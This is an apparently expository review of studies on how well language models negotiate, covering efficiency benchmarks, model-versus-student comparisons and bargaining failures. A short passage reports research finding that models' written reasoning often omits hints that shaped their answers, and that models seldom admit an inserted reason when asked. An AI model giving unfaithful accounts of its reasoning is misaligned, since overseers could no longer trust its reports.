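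The scoring, however, makes this a fixed-pie game. A player's payoff is the change in the number of items it holds, whatever their type. If one player gives 10 X for 3 Y, it scores −7 and the other scores +7. Items only change hands, so the two payoffs always add up to zero. If the players swap 10 X for 10 Y, both score 0, even though each ends with 15 X and 15 Y. Bianchi and colleagues count an equal swap as a tie and leave it out of the win rates. No deal in this game can produce a joint gain, so a model is correct to treat the other player's gain as its own loss.

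One observation from the earlier experiment even points away from fixed-pie thinking. Bianchi and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often said it wanted to diversify and offered 10 X for 3 Y. The scoring counts this as a loss of seven items, but it would be a reasonable offer from a player who has too much X and values variety, and the other player might want X for the same reason. GPT-4 was told to maximise total resources but not how much each item was worth, so it may have misread its goal, but it was behaving as though both players could benefit.

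Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, used a game in which groups of three traded coloured chips that they valued differently. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had a private value, between $0.10 and $1.00, for each of the other colours. If one player valued blue chips at $0.20 and another at $0.90, moving a blue chip from the first to the second created $0.70 of value, which they could share by paying in green chips.

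The researchers recruited 216 people and gave models the same starting positions as the human players. In the version with three colours, groups of GPT-4o agents reached 62% of the largest possible gain and groups of people reached 59%. GPT-4o made cautious proposals that left a good deal for the other players, who usually accepted. A negotiator who saw every gain for someone else as a personal loss would be unlikely to bargain this way. Still, the GPT-4o agents and the people each missed around 40% of the available gain. Matching people's results doesn't show that a model is free of their errors, and people can miss trades in this game for many reasons.

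### Questions that models don't ask

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared how people and four small OpenAI models negotiated the sale of a house. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000. In 100 mirror-play negotiations per model, the median price was $225,000 for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano.

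The models also used different strategies from people. Shah and colleagues classified the strategies in the conversations and found that active listening and empathetic probing, which draw out what the other person wants, made up 30% of the human strategies but less than 5% of any model's. Anchoring followed by gradual concessions made up 50% of GPT-4.1-nano's strategies and 34% of GPT-4o-mini's, compared with 18% for people. GPT-4.1 did the initial labelling, and its agreement with human reviewers averaged only 0.62, where 1 would be perfect. The gap in listening and probing is wide enough that it would probably remain even if some labels were wrong.

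The missing questions would matter a lot in the job offer. Suppose the candidate doesn't know whether the employer cares more about salary or office attendance. If the employer shares the candidate's priorities, trading one issue for the other adds nothing to their combined score, which is 60 points however they settle the two issues. If the employer has the original example's priorities, the same trade adds 20 points. The candidate could find out by asking the employer which issue matters more. Negotiators who expect total opposition may never ask, so a lack of questions is a plausible symptom of fixed-pie thinking.

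It could also be a sensible response to the house sale, where price was the only issue that counted. Questions might have helped a buyer get a larger share of the $10,000 between the two limits, but they could not have increased that total. Shah and colleagues also report that o4-mini used logrolling in 6% of its strategies as a buyer. Logrolling requires a second issue, so the model had presumably raised something besides price, even though doing so earned it no credit.

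Shah and colleagues make a stronger argument about how little the models adapted. They varied each side's outside options and time pressure, and the models mostly ignored the changes. For example, sellers in a weak position still opened high. The buyers' opening offers are harder to interpret. Buyers usually opened at $225,000, which Shah and colleagues describe as a failure to infer how much room there was to negotiate. But the published buyer prompts for the scenarios with unequal power give $225,000 as the target price, so a buyer who opened there may just have been following instructions.

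The house sale is typical of research on bargaining models. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) notes that evaluations of models commonly use price negotiations between a buyer and a seller, which often involve a single zero-sum issue. The paper itself uses a job offer with several issues.

### Testing the belief

No published study appears to have given language models a questionnaire about zero-sum beliefs, or the stories about olive oil and cars that Johnson and colleagues gave to people. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the belief, using 160 negotiations between models over a job offer or a supply contract. Each negotiation had five issues with five levels each. The two sides could trade two of the issues against each other, and they wanted the same outcome on another.

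The models reached a deal 96.2% of the time, but the deals lost an average of 20.5% of the available joint value. They missed the best outcome on the compatible issue in 76.6% of deals. People in the experiments that Thompson and Hrebec reviewed reached a lose-lose agreement only about a fifth of the time, although the scenarios differed. Deception was not the main reason for the losses, since models told to describe their priorities truthfully still lost 19.5% of the value. Models allowed to mislead lost 21.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

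Li and colleagues also calculated the result of picking at random from the deals that both sides would accept. Such a deal would lose 24.1% of the joint value and miss the best outcome on the compatible issue 75.2% of the time. The models were slightly better than chance overall and no better than chance on the compatible issue. This doesn't look quite like a belief that the two sides' interests conflict, because two negotiators who expected a fight over the compatible issue and split the difference would settle on the middle level and almost never get the best one. Results close to chance could also mean that the models paid little attention to the issue.

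After each negotiation, Li and colleagues gave a model the transcript and one side's payoff table and asked it to report the other side's priorities. Thompson and Hastie had similarly asked people to fill in a blank table. The model identified the compatible issue 36.9% of the time and the other side's top priority 51.2% of the time.

They then tested whether the model was projecting its own priorities onto the other side. They gave the transcript to a model that had not taken part in the negotiation and changed only the payoff table it was given as its own. The model named a negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when its table matched that negotiator's priorities, and 51.6% of the time when its table had the opposite priorities.

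This is the best evidence for the view that models share the human error. The candidate and the employer in the job offer project their priorities onto each other in the same way, but the models did so only partly. The two sides had different top priorities in every scenario, so a negotiator who always projected its own would have been wrong every time, and the models were right about half the time. Their failure to name the compatible issue is also ambiguous, since a model that doesn't list an issue as compatible may have no opinion about it.

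A single model answered all the questions about beliefs, and Li and colleagues don't name the two model families that negotiated. The omission matters because models vary widely. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 standard games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Those games didn't involve negotiating a contract, but differences this large make it risky to attribute one bargaining habit to language models in general.

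Ability also matters. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models realised more of the available gain in supply-chain bargaining, and Zhu and colleagues found that extra help with reasoning about the other side improved results much more for weaker models than for the strongest. Some newer models still leave value unclaimed. In the simulated commerce of *From Chats to Markets* (2026), Claude came within a small margin of the Pareto frontier 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 14.5% of the time, even though agreement was easy to reach. Those figures measure deals, so they can't show whether a fixed-pie belief caused the shortfall.

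## The case that the strongest models find mutual gains as well as trained people

Few of the bargaining experiments described so far gave people and models the same case, and many used small or outdated models. PieArena, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, tests stronger models and includes a human baseline. In a job negotiation with six issues, pairs of business students reached an average efficiency of 0.874, while two copies of GPT-5 reached 0.960. Several other well-known models scored well below the students, so GPT-5's result does not hold for language models in general.

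### The cases and the models

Zhu and colleagues adapted their scenarios from negotiation courses for MBA students. Some scenarios contain trades that help both sides, and others contain none.

| Scenario | Issues | Who negotiated | Can a trade raise the joint gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnyderMed (a short-term consulting job) | 6 | Student pairs; two copies of one model | Yes |
| Hire Talent (a senior marketing job) | 7 | Different models; students against GPT-5 | Yes |
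| IP License (rights to a health compound) | 2 | Different models | Yes |
| Service Quote (an urgent clean-up job) | 1 | Different models | No |
| Main Street (sale of a small property) | 1 | Students against GPT-5 | No |
| Site Purchase | 1 | Models under consideration | No acceptable deal exists |

In SnyderMed, a recruiter and a candidate negotiate the start date, division, office, monthly salary, signing bonus and housing allowance. Some of the trades involve only money. The candidate needs cash early and, up to a limit, values a signing bonus more than the same amount of salary. The bonus costs the firm slightly more than salary would. Suppose a $1,000 bonus is worth $1,300 to the candidate and costs the firm $1,050. Paying it instead of $1,000 of salary adds $250 to the joint gain. Negotiators who thought of pay as a single sum to divide would miss this gain.

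In IP License, a less familiar kind of mutual gain comes from a difference of opinion. An inventor is optimistic that regulators will approve a compound, and the firm buying the rights is pessimistic. If the inventor puts the chance of approval at 60% and the firm puts it at 20%, they can replace $10 million of the upfront payment with a $25 million bonus payable on approval. On average, the inventor expects to receive $15 million from the bonus and the firm expects to pay $5 million, so both expect to be $5 million better off.

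Zhu and colleagues ran Site Purchase six times with each of 232 models, after dropping those that didn't respond reliably from an initial 326. The buyer in that case needs complete freedom over how to use the site, and the seller will sell only if its current use continues, so both should walk away whatever the price. Only 149 models did so every time. The case is a useful check for the opposite of fixed-pie thinking, because a model that always expects a solution for both sides would invent one.

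Of those 149 models, 20 completed six trial runs of SnyderMed with valid terms that beat both sides' walk-away values. The researchers then removed models that were unstable, unavailable or nearly identical to others, and added newly released ones, for a final set of 13. They didn't select models for efficiency, but they did remove most of those that couldn't finish a long negotiation. A low score among the 13 is therefore less likely to come from a model losing track of the conversation, as may have happened with the 2023 models that Davidson and colleagues tested.

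### Models and student pairs on the same job

Each model negotiated SnyderMed 20 times in mirror-play, and 23 pairs of students negotiated the same case. The models in the table had no scaffold. The efficiency figures cover only completed deals, and the next column counts each failed negotiation as zero. The last column shows how often a model correctly calculated its own score in Hire Talent and IP License.

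| Model | Deals out of 20 | Efficiency of deals | With failures as zero | Against the students' 0.874 | Correct calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 | 0.960 | 0.91 | Better | 99.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20 | 0.953 | 0.95 | Better | 94.6% |
| Grok 4 | 18 | 0.943 | 0.85 | Better | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19 | 0.924 | 0.88 | No significant difference | 100% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 16 | 0.902 | 0.72 | No significant difference | 80.6% |
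| Grok 3 | 19 | 0.854 | 0.81 | No significant difference | 15.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18 | 0.842 | 0.76 | No significant difference | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 | 0.822 | 0.78 | Worse | 80.0% |
| ERNIE 4.5 (Baidu) | 16 | 0.814 | 0.65 | Worse | 44.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 | 0.805 | 0.72 | Worse | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 | 0.800 | 0.76 | Worse | 83.0% |
| o4-mini-high | 19 | 0.780 | 0.74 | Worse | 95.8% |
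| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 | 0.754 | 0.75 | Worse | 12.0% |

A randomly chosen GPT-5 deal would be more efficient than a randomly chosen student deal about 79% of the time. But the student deal would be more efficient than a randomly chosen Claude Opus 4.5 deal about 83% of the time.

Counting failed negotiations as zero weakens the case for some models. Grok 4's score drops from 0.943 to 0.85, while Gemini 3 Pro's stays the same because it closed every negotiation. The students' average would also drop if any pairs failed to agree. Some of the models' failures may be clerical, because a deal counted only if both copies of the model wrote down identical terms.

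Poor arithmetic probably explains part of the difference between the models. All three models that beat the students calculated their own scores correctly more than 93% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely did. But o4-mini-high was right 96% of the time and still had the second-lowest efficiency. Grok 3 was usually wrong and did about as well as the students, perhaps because a negotiator can recognise a good trade without calculating the total score.

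Claude Opus 4.5's result is the hardest to explain by carelessness. Its deals varied far less than the students', and the 95% confidence interval for its average is only about 0.79 to 0.81. Random slips should have scattered its scores more. It seems to have settled for much the same kind of deal each time, which could reflect a wrong belief about the other side, a preference for even compromises or a habit of stopping at the first acceptable package.

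GPT-5's average score of 0.960 is easier to interpret, because a negotiator who firmly believed that the other side wanted the opposite on every issue, and acted on that belief throughout, would be very unlikely to score that high on a case with this many trades. GPT-5 might still start with the belief and drop it after a few messages, as successful beginners did in Thompson and Hastie's experiments. GPT-5.2 came out after GPT-5 and did not outscore it, so "strongest" here does not simply mean newest.

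The models may also have had help from their training text. SnyderMed resembles a standard classroom exercise, and a model that recognises the type will know to look for trades. Students on a negotiation course have the same advantage, so the comparison is still reasonably fair, but it is weaker evidence of how either would do in a negotiation that doesn't look like an exercise.

### What splitting the difference would score

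In the worked job offer, a pair that met in the middle on every issue scored 0.70 without learning anything about each other. The equivalent figure for SnyderMed would help in interpreting these scores, but Zhu and colleagues describe the payoffs in words and keep many of the exact numbers private to avoid releasing the full role instructions. A pair also couldn't meet in the middle on every issue in SnyderMed, because the start date has only two options and they would have to choose one at random.

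The table shows how much the missing number matters by using three possible baselines. For each one, it gives (E − B) / (1 − B), where E is the efficiency a pair reached and B is the split-the-difference baseline. This is the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that the pair found.

| | Baseline 0.60 | Baseline 0.70 | Baseline 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 87% | 80% |
| Students | 69% | 58% | 37% |
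| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 18% | −23% |

GPT-5 did well under all of these assumptions. Claude Opus 4.5's result depends almost entirely on the baseline. With a baseline of 0.60, it found half of the available mutual gains, but with a baseline of 0.80, it did no better than it would have by splitting everything. The students look competent in the first column and rather poor in the last. Because everyone negotiated the same case, the baseline doesn't affect the ranking, and GPT-5 stays ahead of the students throughout.

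Zeckhauser also argues that private information can keep even careful bargainers from reaching a fully efficient deal, so GPT-5's falling a few hundredths short of a perfect score needn't reflect any mistake.

### Students against GPT-5

In mirror-play, a model may find it unusually easy to understand a copy of itself, so Zhu and colleagues also had students negotiate directly with GPT-5. The students had taken a full semester of negotiation classes, and those who played Hire Talent also received coaching on trades between issues just before they started.

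The Hire Talent negotiation has seven issues, including salary, start date, location, vacation and a special assignment that is possible with only one of the start dates. The two sides can trade concessions on several of these, and they may agree on at least one policy, such as more work in the office. Students and GPT-5 reached a deal in 51 of 55 sessions. From these the researchers drew a sample of 40 in which students played each role equally often and spoke first as often as GPT-5 did. On average, the students took 53.8% of the joint gain and GPT-5 took 46.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

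Zhu and colleagues interpret this only as a lack of evidence for a medium or large difference. The confidence interval for the students' share runs from 44.5% to 62.9%, so the students could still have a real advantage. GPT-5 also had a scaffold in these sessions, though the same scaffold barely changed its score in mirror-play.

A larger problem is that a share of the joint gain measures value claiming. In the worked job offer, the candidate and the employer each take 50% whether they settle at 35 points each or find the best deal at 50 points each. The result from Hire Talent therefore shows that GPT-5 was competitive with trained students at claiming value, but not that the pairs found the available trades. The average joint gain was 51,070 points, but we can't calculate efficiency from that without knowing the largest possible total.

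In Main Street, a negotiation over a single price, GPT-5 played the buyer and captured 60.3% of a fixed $200,000, while the student sellers got 39.7%. It also beat the students when it had no scaffold. A negotiation over one price can't reveal fixed-pie thinking, but the result suggests that GPT-5's efficient deals in SnyderMed don't come from a general readiness to concede.

The students all came from one school. In an online post, Zhu and colleagues call them "trained Yale MBAs", although only 24 of the 55 people who played Hire Talent gave an MBA as their programme. Most of the rest were on other business courses. Professionals might do better than students, although Zhu and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Herbst and Schwarz in which professional negotiators did not significantly outperform students with some training. The general public would probably do worse, so the models may compare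 more favourably with most people than with these students.

### When the other side is a different model

Someone who sends a model to negotiate usually can't choose what the other side sends. Zhu and colleagues had each model negotiate with each of the others six times in each role, for a total of 936 negotiations per scenario. They ranked the models by the share of the joint gain each took, after adjusting for who spoke first and for any advantage built into a role.

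Without a scaffold, GPT-5 came first overall, mainly because it dominated the haggling over a single price. Claude Opus 4.5 came first in Hire Talent. Across the two multi-issue scenarios, Claude took an average of 58.9% of the joint gain, more than any other model, although two copies of it had left a fifth of the possible gain in SnyderMed unclaimed. The scenarios differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it shows that a model's rank by the share it claims may be a poor guide to the value it creates. A company that chose its negotiating agent from the ranking might get a larger share of a smaller joint gain.

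A simple game shows why results from copies negotiating with each other can mislead. Suppose two people each choose an agent to negotiate the job offer in the worked example. The agent can be a trader, which proposes the best package and accepts reasonable changes to it, or a hard bargainer, which insists on two more levels of the issue the other side cares about most.

| Agents | First side | Second side | Joint gain |
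|---|---|---|---|
| Trader and trader | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Hard bargainer and trader | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Hard bargainer and hard bargainer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In mirror-play the trader has an efficiency of 1.00. But if everyone uses traders, anyone can gain 10 points by using a hard bargainer instead. People will keep switching until a quarter of the agents are hard bargainers, when both kinds average 45 points and nobody gains by changing. The average joint gain is then 90, so efficiency falls to 0.90, even though most agents would still make the perfect deal with a copy of themselves.

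Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, ran this kind of analysis on real models. They treated the choice of a model as a move in a larger game, estimated what each choice earns against each of the others and looked for equilibria, where nobody gains by switching. The agents divided a set of items they valued differently, so they could raise their combined payoff by giving each item to whoever wanted it more. The study covered nine versions of language models, agents trained by reinforcement learning and agents that followed fixed rules.

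The researchers measured regret (what someone loses by not choosing the best agent available), the total value created, and whether either side would rather have had the other's items. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the hardest to exploit and offered the best balance between total value and fairness. If models bargained successfully mostly by treating the other side's gains as losses, the agents that protected themselves best should have done badly on total value and fairness.

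The weaker agents in the study, Gemini and Claude models, instead showed consistent weaknesses against a rigid strategy that the researchers called Tough. Holding firm against such an opponent is a separate skill from finding a trade with a willing one, and mirror-play mostly tests the ability to find trades. Companies have since replaced all the models in the study, so its ranking is out of date, but the method would work equally well on their successors.

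### Newer models and less tidy negotiations

All 13 models in PieArena date from 2025, and the newest, GPT-5.2, came out in December. Tests on other games suggest that the link between general ability and joint gain has continued. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 30 models and 5,000 games in which up to ten agents divide items, negotiate treaties or agree on a public budget. More capable models reached more efficient outcomes, but they also took more from weaker opponents, and the shift from fair to exploitative play occurs among models already at the frontier. Replacing an agent with a more capable one could therefore raise the joint gain but leave the other side worse off. Letting models reason for longer did not reliably improve their bargaining.

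The number of parties matters because every PieArena negotiation has only two. Each negotiator has one other side's priorities to discover, whereas in a ten-party negotiation each has nine, and a trade that suits two parties may harm the other eight. Differences in ability between the agents had less effect in treaty bargaining than in the other two games, so the structure of a negotiation also affects how much a weaker side can lose.

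PieArena also tells every negotiator exactly what each term is worth. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that real users often struggle to say what they want, and that their preferences may not add up neatly across issues. A candidate might refuse to put a price on safety at work, for example. An agent negotiating for that candidate could understand the employer perfectly and still propose a bad trade because it has misunderstood its own client.

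Some evidence suggests that newer agents still have trouble valuing resources, even when the rules of a game specify the payoffs. *SidConArena* (Feng, 2026) tested agents in an open-ended bargaining game in which trade can benefit everyone and players also have to plan their investments. Stronger models earned more, as they did in the other studies, but the agents still misjudged what resources were worth and bargained passively. An agent that waits for offers will miss many trades in such a game, whether or not it thinks the pie is fixed.

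## The case that models see the trade but fail to make it

An agent can know what the other side wants and still make a poor deal. Suppose the employer in the job offer learns that the candidate cares most about salary. Starting from the midpoint, where each side has 35 points, the employer raises the salary to the top level and asks for nothing in return. The candidate now has 55 points and the employer has 25. The joint gain has risen from 70 to 80 because salary is worth more to the candidate than to the employer, but the employer is 10 points worse off. If the employer had also secured an end to remote days, each side would have had 45.

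Cosentino and colleagues at the software company Salesforce argue that language models bargain much like this employer. They see working out what the other side wants and using that knowledge as separate abilities, and they think current models are much better at the first.

### A car sale with ten terms

Cosentino and colleagues had two copies of Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, negotiate the sale of a car. The ten terms were price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. These terms had new random weights in each trial, so a buyer might care a great deal about the interior in one trial and hardly at all in the next. Some preferences had a fixed direction, such as buyers always wanting a lower price. The researchers rescaled each side's results so that 0 was its walk-away value and 1 was the value of its ideal contract.

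In some trials, the prompt also listed the other side's priorities as critical, important or flexible. The researchers ran 100 trials in which neither side received such a list, 100 in which only the buyer did, 100 in which only the seller did and 100 in which both did. Prompts with the list also described the other side's critical items as leverage and advised agents never to give away what the other side valued without getting something in return. The researchers then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, another open model.

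| Who had the list | Qwen: buyer | Qwen: seller | Qwen: no deal | DeepSeek: buyer | DeepSeek: seller | DeepSeek: no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.640 | 0.411 | 11% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.627 | 0.448 | 5% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.710 | 0.395 | 10% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.681 | 0.440 | 8% |

With Qwen, giving only the seller the list raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. Giving only the buyer the list barely changed either score.

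The contracts suggest that the sellers lost out by conceding on terms other than price. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior did not get a higher price in return. The final price was within about $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way.

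In 123 sedan sales, the first price proposed predicted the final price well, but how much each side cared about price predicted it poorly. If the agents had been trading across terms, sellers who cared mostly about price should have got higher prices and given ground on other terms.

### What the agents wrote and what they offered

Both models write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they reply. To measure belief accuracy, the researchers had a language model read each trace and list what the agent thought the other side wanted, such as a lower price. A belief counted as correct if it concerned one of the five terms that mattered most to the other side and had the direction right. Informed agents' accuracy passed about 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation, although the sellers' accuracy rose more slowly. Uninformed agents were less accurate, but still did better than chance.

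The researchers then compared each offer with the same agent's previous offer, and calculated two quantities:

- Concession towards the other side: c = Σ max(0, d × Δ), summed over the terms that the trace mentions. Δ is the change in the offer on a term, as a fraction of its range, and d is +1 or −1 depending on which direction the agent thinks the other side prefers.
- Own gain: g = (1/K) Σ sign(θ) × Δ, summed over the agent's own K most important terms. The sign of the weight θ gives the direction that the agent itself prefers.

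Suppose a seller's two top priorities are a high price and a large down payment. The seller believes that the buyer wants a lower price and reduces the price by a tenth of its range, so c is 0.10. If the seller changes nothing else, the seller's own gain is −0.10 / 2 = −0.05. If the seller also raises the down payment by two tenths of its range, the seller's own gain is (−0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = +0.05. Cosentino and colleagues would expect a strategic agent to make the second kind of offer, in which both c and the agent's own gain are above zero.

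The agents seldom made the trade. When they made a concession, their own gain on that turn was typically near zero or negative. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. Sellers generally moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while Qwen buyers moved away from what they thought the seller wanted. DeepSeek buyers were more accommodating, so the pattern was more consistent among sellers. Prompting agents to write out a trade before every offer did not make their deals more efficient.

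### How this differs from fixed-pie thinking

The informed car sellers, unlike negotiators with a fixed-pie belief, had a correct list of the buyer's priorities. They repeated it in their reasoning and then gave the buyer much of what was on it. Correcting a fixed-pie belief would not have helped them, because they didn't hold one.

But Cosentino and colleagues judge success mainly by how much the informed side gains for itself, which is value claiming. Information did help the agents create value. When both agents had the list, the average distance between their deal and the Pareto frontier fell by about a third, from 0.084 to 0.053 with Qwen and from 0.109 to 0.074 with DeepSeek, measured on the same scale as the scores.

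The employer who raises the salary and asks for nothing in return completes half of a logroll, which also increases the joint gain. The car study is therefore stronger evidence that models fail to benefit from a trade than that they fail to make one. It also doesn't show whether uninformed agents held a fixed-pie belief or simply lacked information, since either could explain why their deals were further from the frontier.

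### Weighing the evidence from the car sale

The seller's loss of 0.044 could be due to chance, since each average has a standard error of about 0.02. With DeepSeek the loss was only 0.016. The averages also appear to cover only completed deals, and Qwen pairs failed to agree more often when only the seller had the list. If each failure counts as zero, the Qwen buyer's average is about the same with an informed seller (0.56) as with an uninformed one (0.57), while the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. The list brought the seller no visible benefit, but the results are too uncertain to say how much harm it did, if any.

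The measure of own gain has a more serious problem, because negotiators usually open high and then come down. Suppose the candidate in the job offer first asks for everything they want, which would give them 70 points and the employer 10. They then offer to give up all remote days, which produces the best possible deal, with 50 points each. But the salary is the same as in the candidate's previous offer, and remote days have gone from the candidate's best option to their worst, so the own gain over those two issues is −0.5. The measure would count this offer as an uncompensated concession. It might penalise informed agents in particular, since they know which terms to give up.

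The instructions may also have made the agents more generous. Each side's walk-away value was the worst contract within its limits, and the agents were told repeatedly that any deal above it was better than none. Agents also named only the terms they wanted to change, and the software filled in the rest from the other side's offer. A seller who replied only about the price would have accepted the buyer's choice of interior and warranty by default.

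High belief accuracy is not very surprising either, because informed agents had the answers in their prompts. And a trace that mentions the buyer's priorities doesn't prove that they affected the offer. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that when a hint influenced DeepSeek-R1's answer, the model's reasoning failed to acknowledge the hint about a quarter of the time. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that, in nine open models, the written reasoning often continued after the model had settled on its answer.

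Reasoning traces can affect a model's answers, however. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, from the same two model families as in the car sale. They asked for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and added to the model's trace a reason to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein. The obvious choice appeared in over 99% of answers before the insertion, but a blatantly hostile reason reduced that to 8% for Qwen and 26% for DeepSeek. When asked about the omission, the models seldom gave the inserted reason. A car seller's note about the buyer's priorities could therefore influence its offer, but so could something absent from the trace.

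*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) examines the gap between belief and action without relying on traces. It uses probes, simple statistical models that estimate what information a language model's internal activity contains. In one set of games, the model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent that followed a fixed strategy. The probe estimated that strategy from the model's internal activity, and the researchers calculated the best reply to that estimate. That reply would have scored higher than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

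Llama 3.1 70B's own play achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random choice. Playing the best reply to the decoded belief would have recovered 96% of the rest. Part of the problem was the model's preference for whichever action was labeled "A". When the researchers altered the model's internal activity to suggest a different opponent strategy, its choices moved in the expected direction in only about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

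These games involve no conversation or contract, so they support only the general claim that a model can contain useful information and fail to act on it. This gap narrowed in more advanced models. For GPT-5.4 mini, it largely closed in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

### Do stronger models have the same problem?

In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a way to tell whether a model negotiates badly because it lacks information or because it uses information poorly. They had 13 models haggle over a price with a simulated buyer or seller whose price limit, urgency and bargaining stance were hidden. They repeated the negotiations, first giving the model the correct probabilities for those hidden facts and then the facts themselves. They also calculated how well a near-optimal strategy would do.

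The difference between the model's normal result and the near-optimal one has three parts. Inference is the gain from giving the model the correct probabilities. Uncertainty is the further gain from replacing those probabilities with facts. Control is the loss that remains when the model has the facts. A model that correctly identifies what the other side wants but can't use that information should have a large control loss.

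| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |

GPT-4o-mini fits the description well, since it performed almost as badly with the facts as without them. Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.7 used the facts effectively. Claude's negative figure means it did better than the calculated strategy, which was only an approximation.

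The result suggests that the failure in the car sale may not extend to the strongest models, but the two tasks are very different. A seller who learns that the buyer will pay up to $45,000 can hold out for a price near that limit, whereas a seller who learns a list of priorities across ten terms still has to construct a trade. In further tests that exposed hidden information, strong models still closed only a limited part of the gap to the near-optimal strategy.

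### Failures when the payoffs are in plain view

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represent three groups. One copy, which could see all the payoffs, proposed a plan from a list of four, and the plan took effect only if all three voted for it.

In one game, a failed vote would leave the proposer's group with 41 points and the other two groups with 42 each. One of the other representatives requested a plan that would give the proposer's group 51 points, its own group 58 and the third group 60. The proposer instead offered a plan that would give the proposer's group 77, the requesting group 33 and the third group 71. The requesting group's representative voted against it, so the proposer's group ended with 41 points when it could have had 51.

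In 60 such games, only 6 ended with a plan that benefited everyone. The number rose to 31 when the proposer also saw how many groups would gain under each plan. Choosing at random would have done about as well, because two of the four plans benefited everyone. The proposer had information about what the other groups wanted, but it may have failed to consider how they would vote, or picked the plan with the highest number for its own group.

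### Running out of time

An agent can also receive a good offer and fail to accept it in time. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* describes hiring negotiations over seven issues with a limit of 240, 300 or 360 seconds. For each message, the simulation deducted the time it would take to say it aloud. The main model was GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which ChatGPT used at the time.

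The agents reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they knew only the total time at the start, and in 32% when each message also showed the remaining time. With a limit of five to nine messages instead of a time limit, they reached a deal in 98 to 100%, so they were able to negotiate the contract.

The offers they let expire were reasonably good. The last offer in a negotiation was worth about 19,500 points to the two sides combined, out of a maximum of 23,800 in the payoff tables. Their outside offers were worth 9,000 combined. The two sides therefore lost about 10,500 points by not accepting the last offer, while a better trade would have added at most about 4,300.

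Telling the agents at every turn to act with urgency worked even better than showing them the seconds left. Because the urgent message did not include the time left, this suggests that part of the agents' difficulty was acting on the deadline. However, the agents had no clock, and the researchers did not test people under the same conditions.

Models also varied widely. Showing the remaining time raised GPT-4.1's deal rate from 45% to 72%, but made almost no difference for Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off. GPT-5, which outscored the business students in PieArena, reached a deal in 1% of negotiations without time updates and 3% with them. It took so long to reason that it usually had time for only two or three messages.

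### Slow deals and deals that lose money

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* covers 9,840 negotiations between nine models over the quantity and price of a supply contract. The buyer knew whether demand was high or low, but the seller did not. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the largest possible gain before subtracting any cost of delay. They took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for ideal bargainers in the theoretical model.

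The prompts specified how much each side lost by waiting. If a side values profit in each round at 90% of its value in the round before, a profit of $1,000 in the first round is worth $810 in the third. The two sides lost between 21 and 34% of the largest possible gain to delay. The loss would usually be smaller in practice, because a round between two models can take seconds. Some of the extra time was useful, since the strongest models took the most rounds and found the best contracts.

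Weaker models sometimes accepted contracts that lost them money, against their instructions. This happened in 19.2% of negotiations with the weakest group of models, 0.6% with the middle group and none with the strongest. Most of these mistakes came from buyers who overestimated their revenue. For example, a buyer who expects to sell about 40 units at $60 each will take in about $2,400, so paying $2,500 for them loses money. Calculating revenue correctly would help such a buyer more than understanding the seller better.

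The Qwen car sellers' readiness to concede may partly reflect a tendency of that model family, although DeepSeek-R1 sellers made similar concessions. In the supply-chain study, when the leading models from three companies negotiated with one another, Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the joint gain as a seller, compared with 43% for GPT-5.2 and 48% for Gemini 3 Pro.

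## Whether a mistaken belief about the other side explains the missed value

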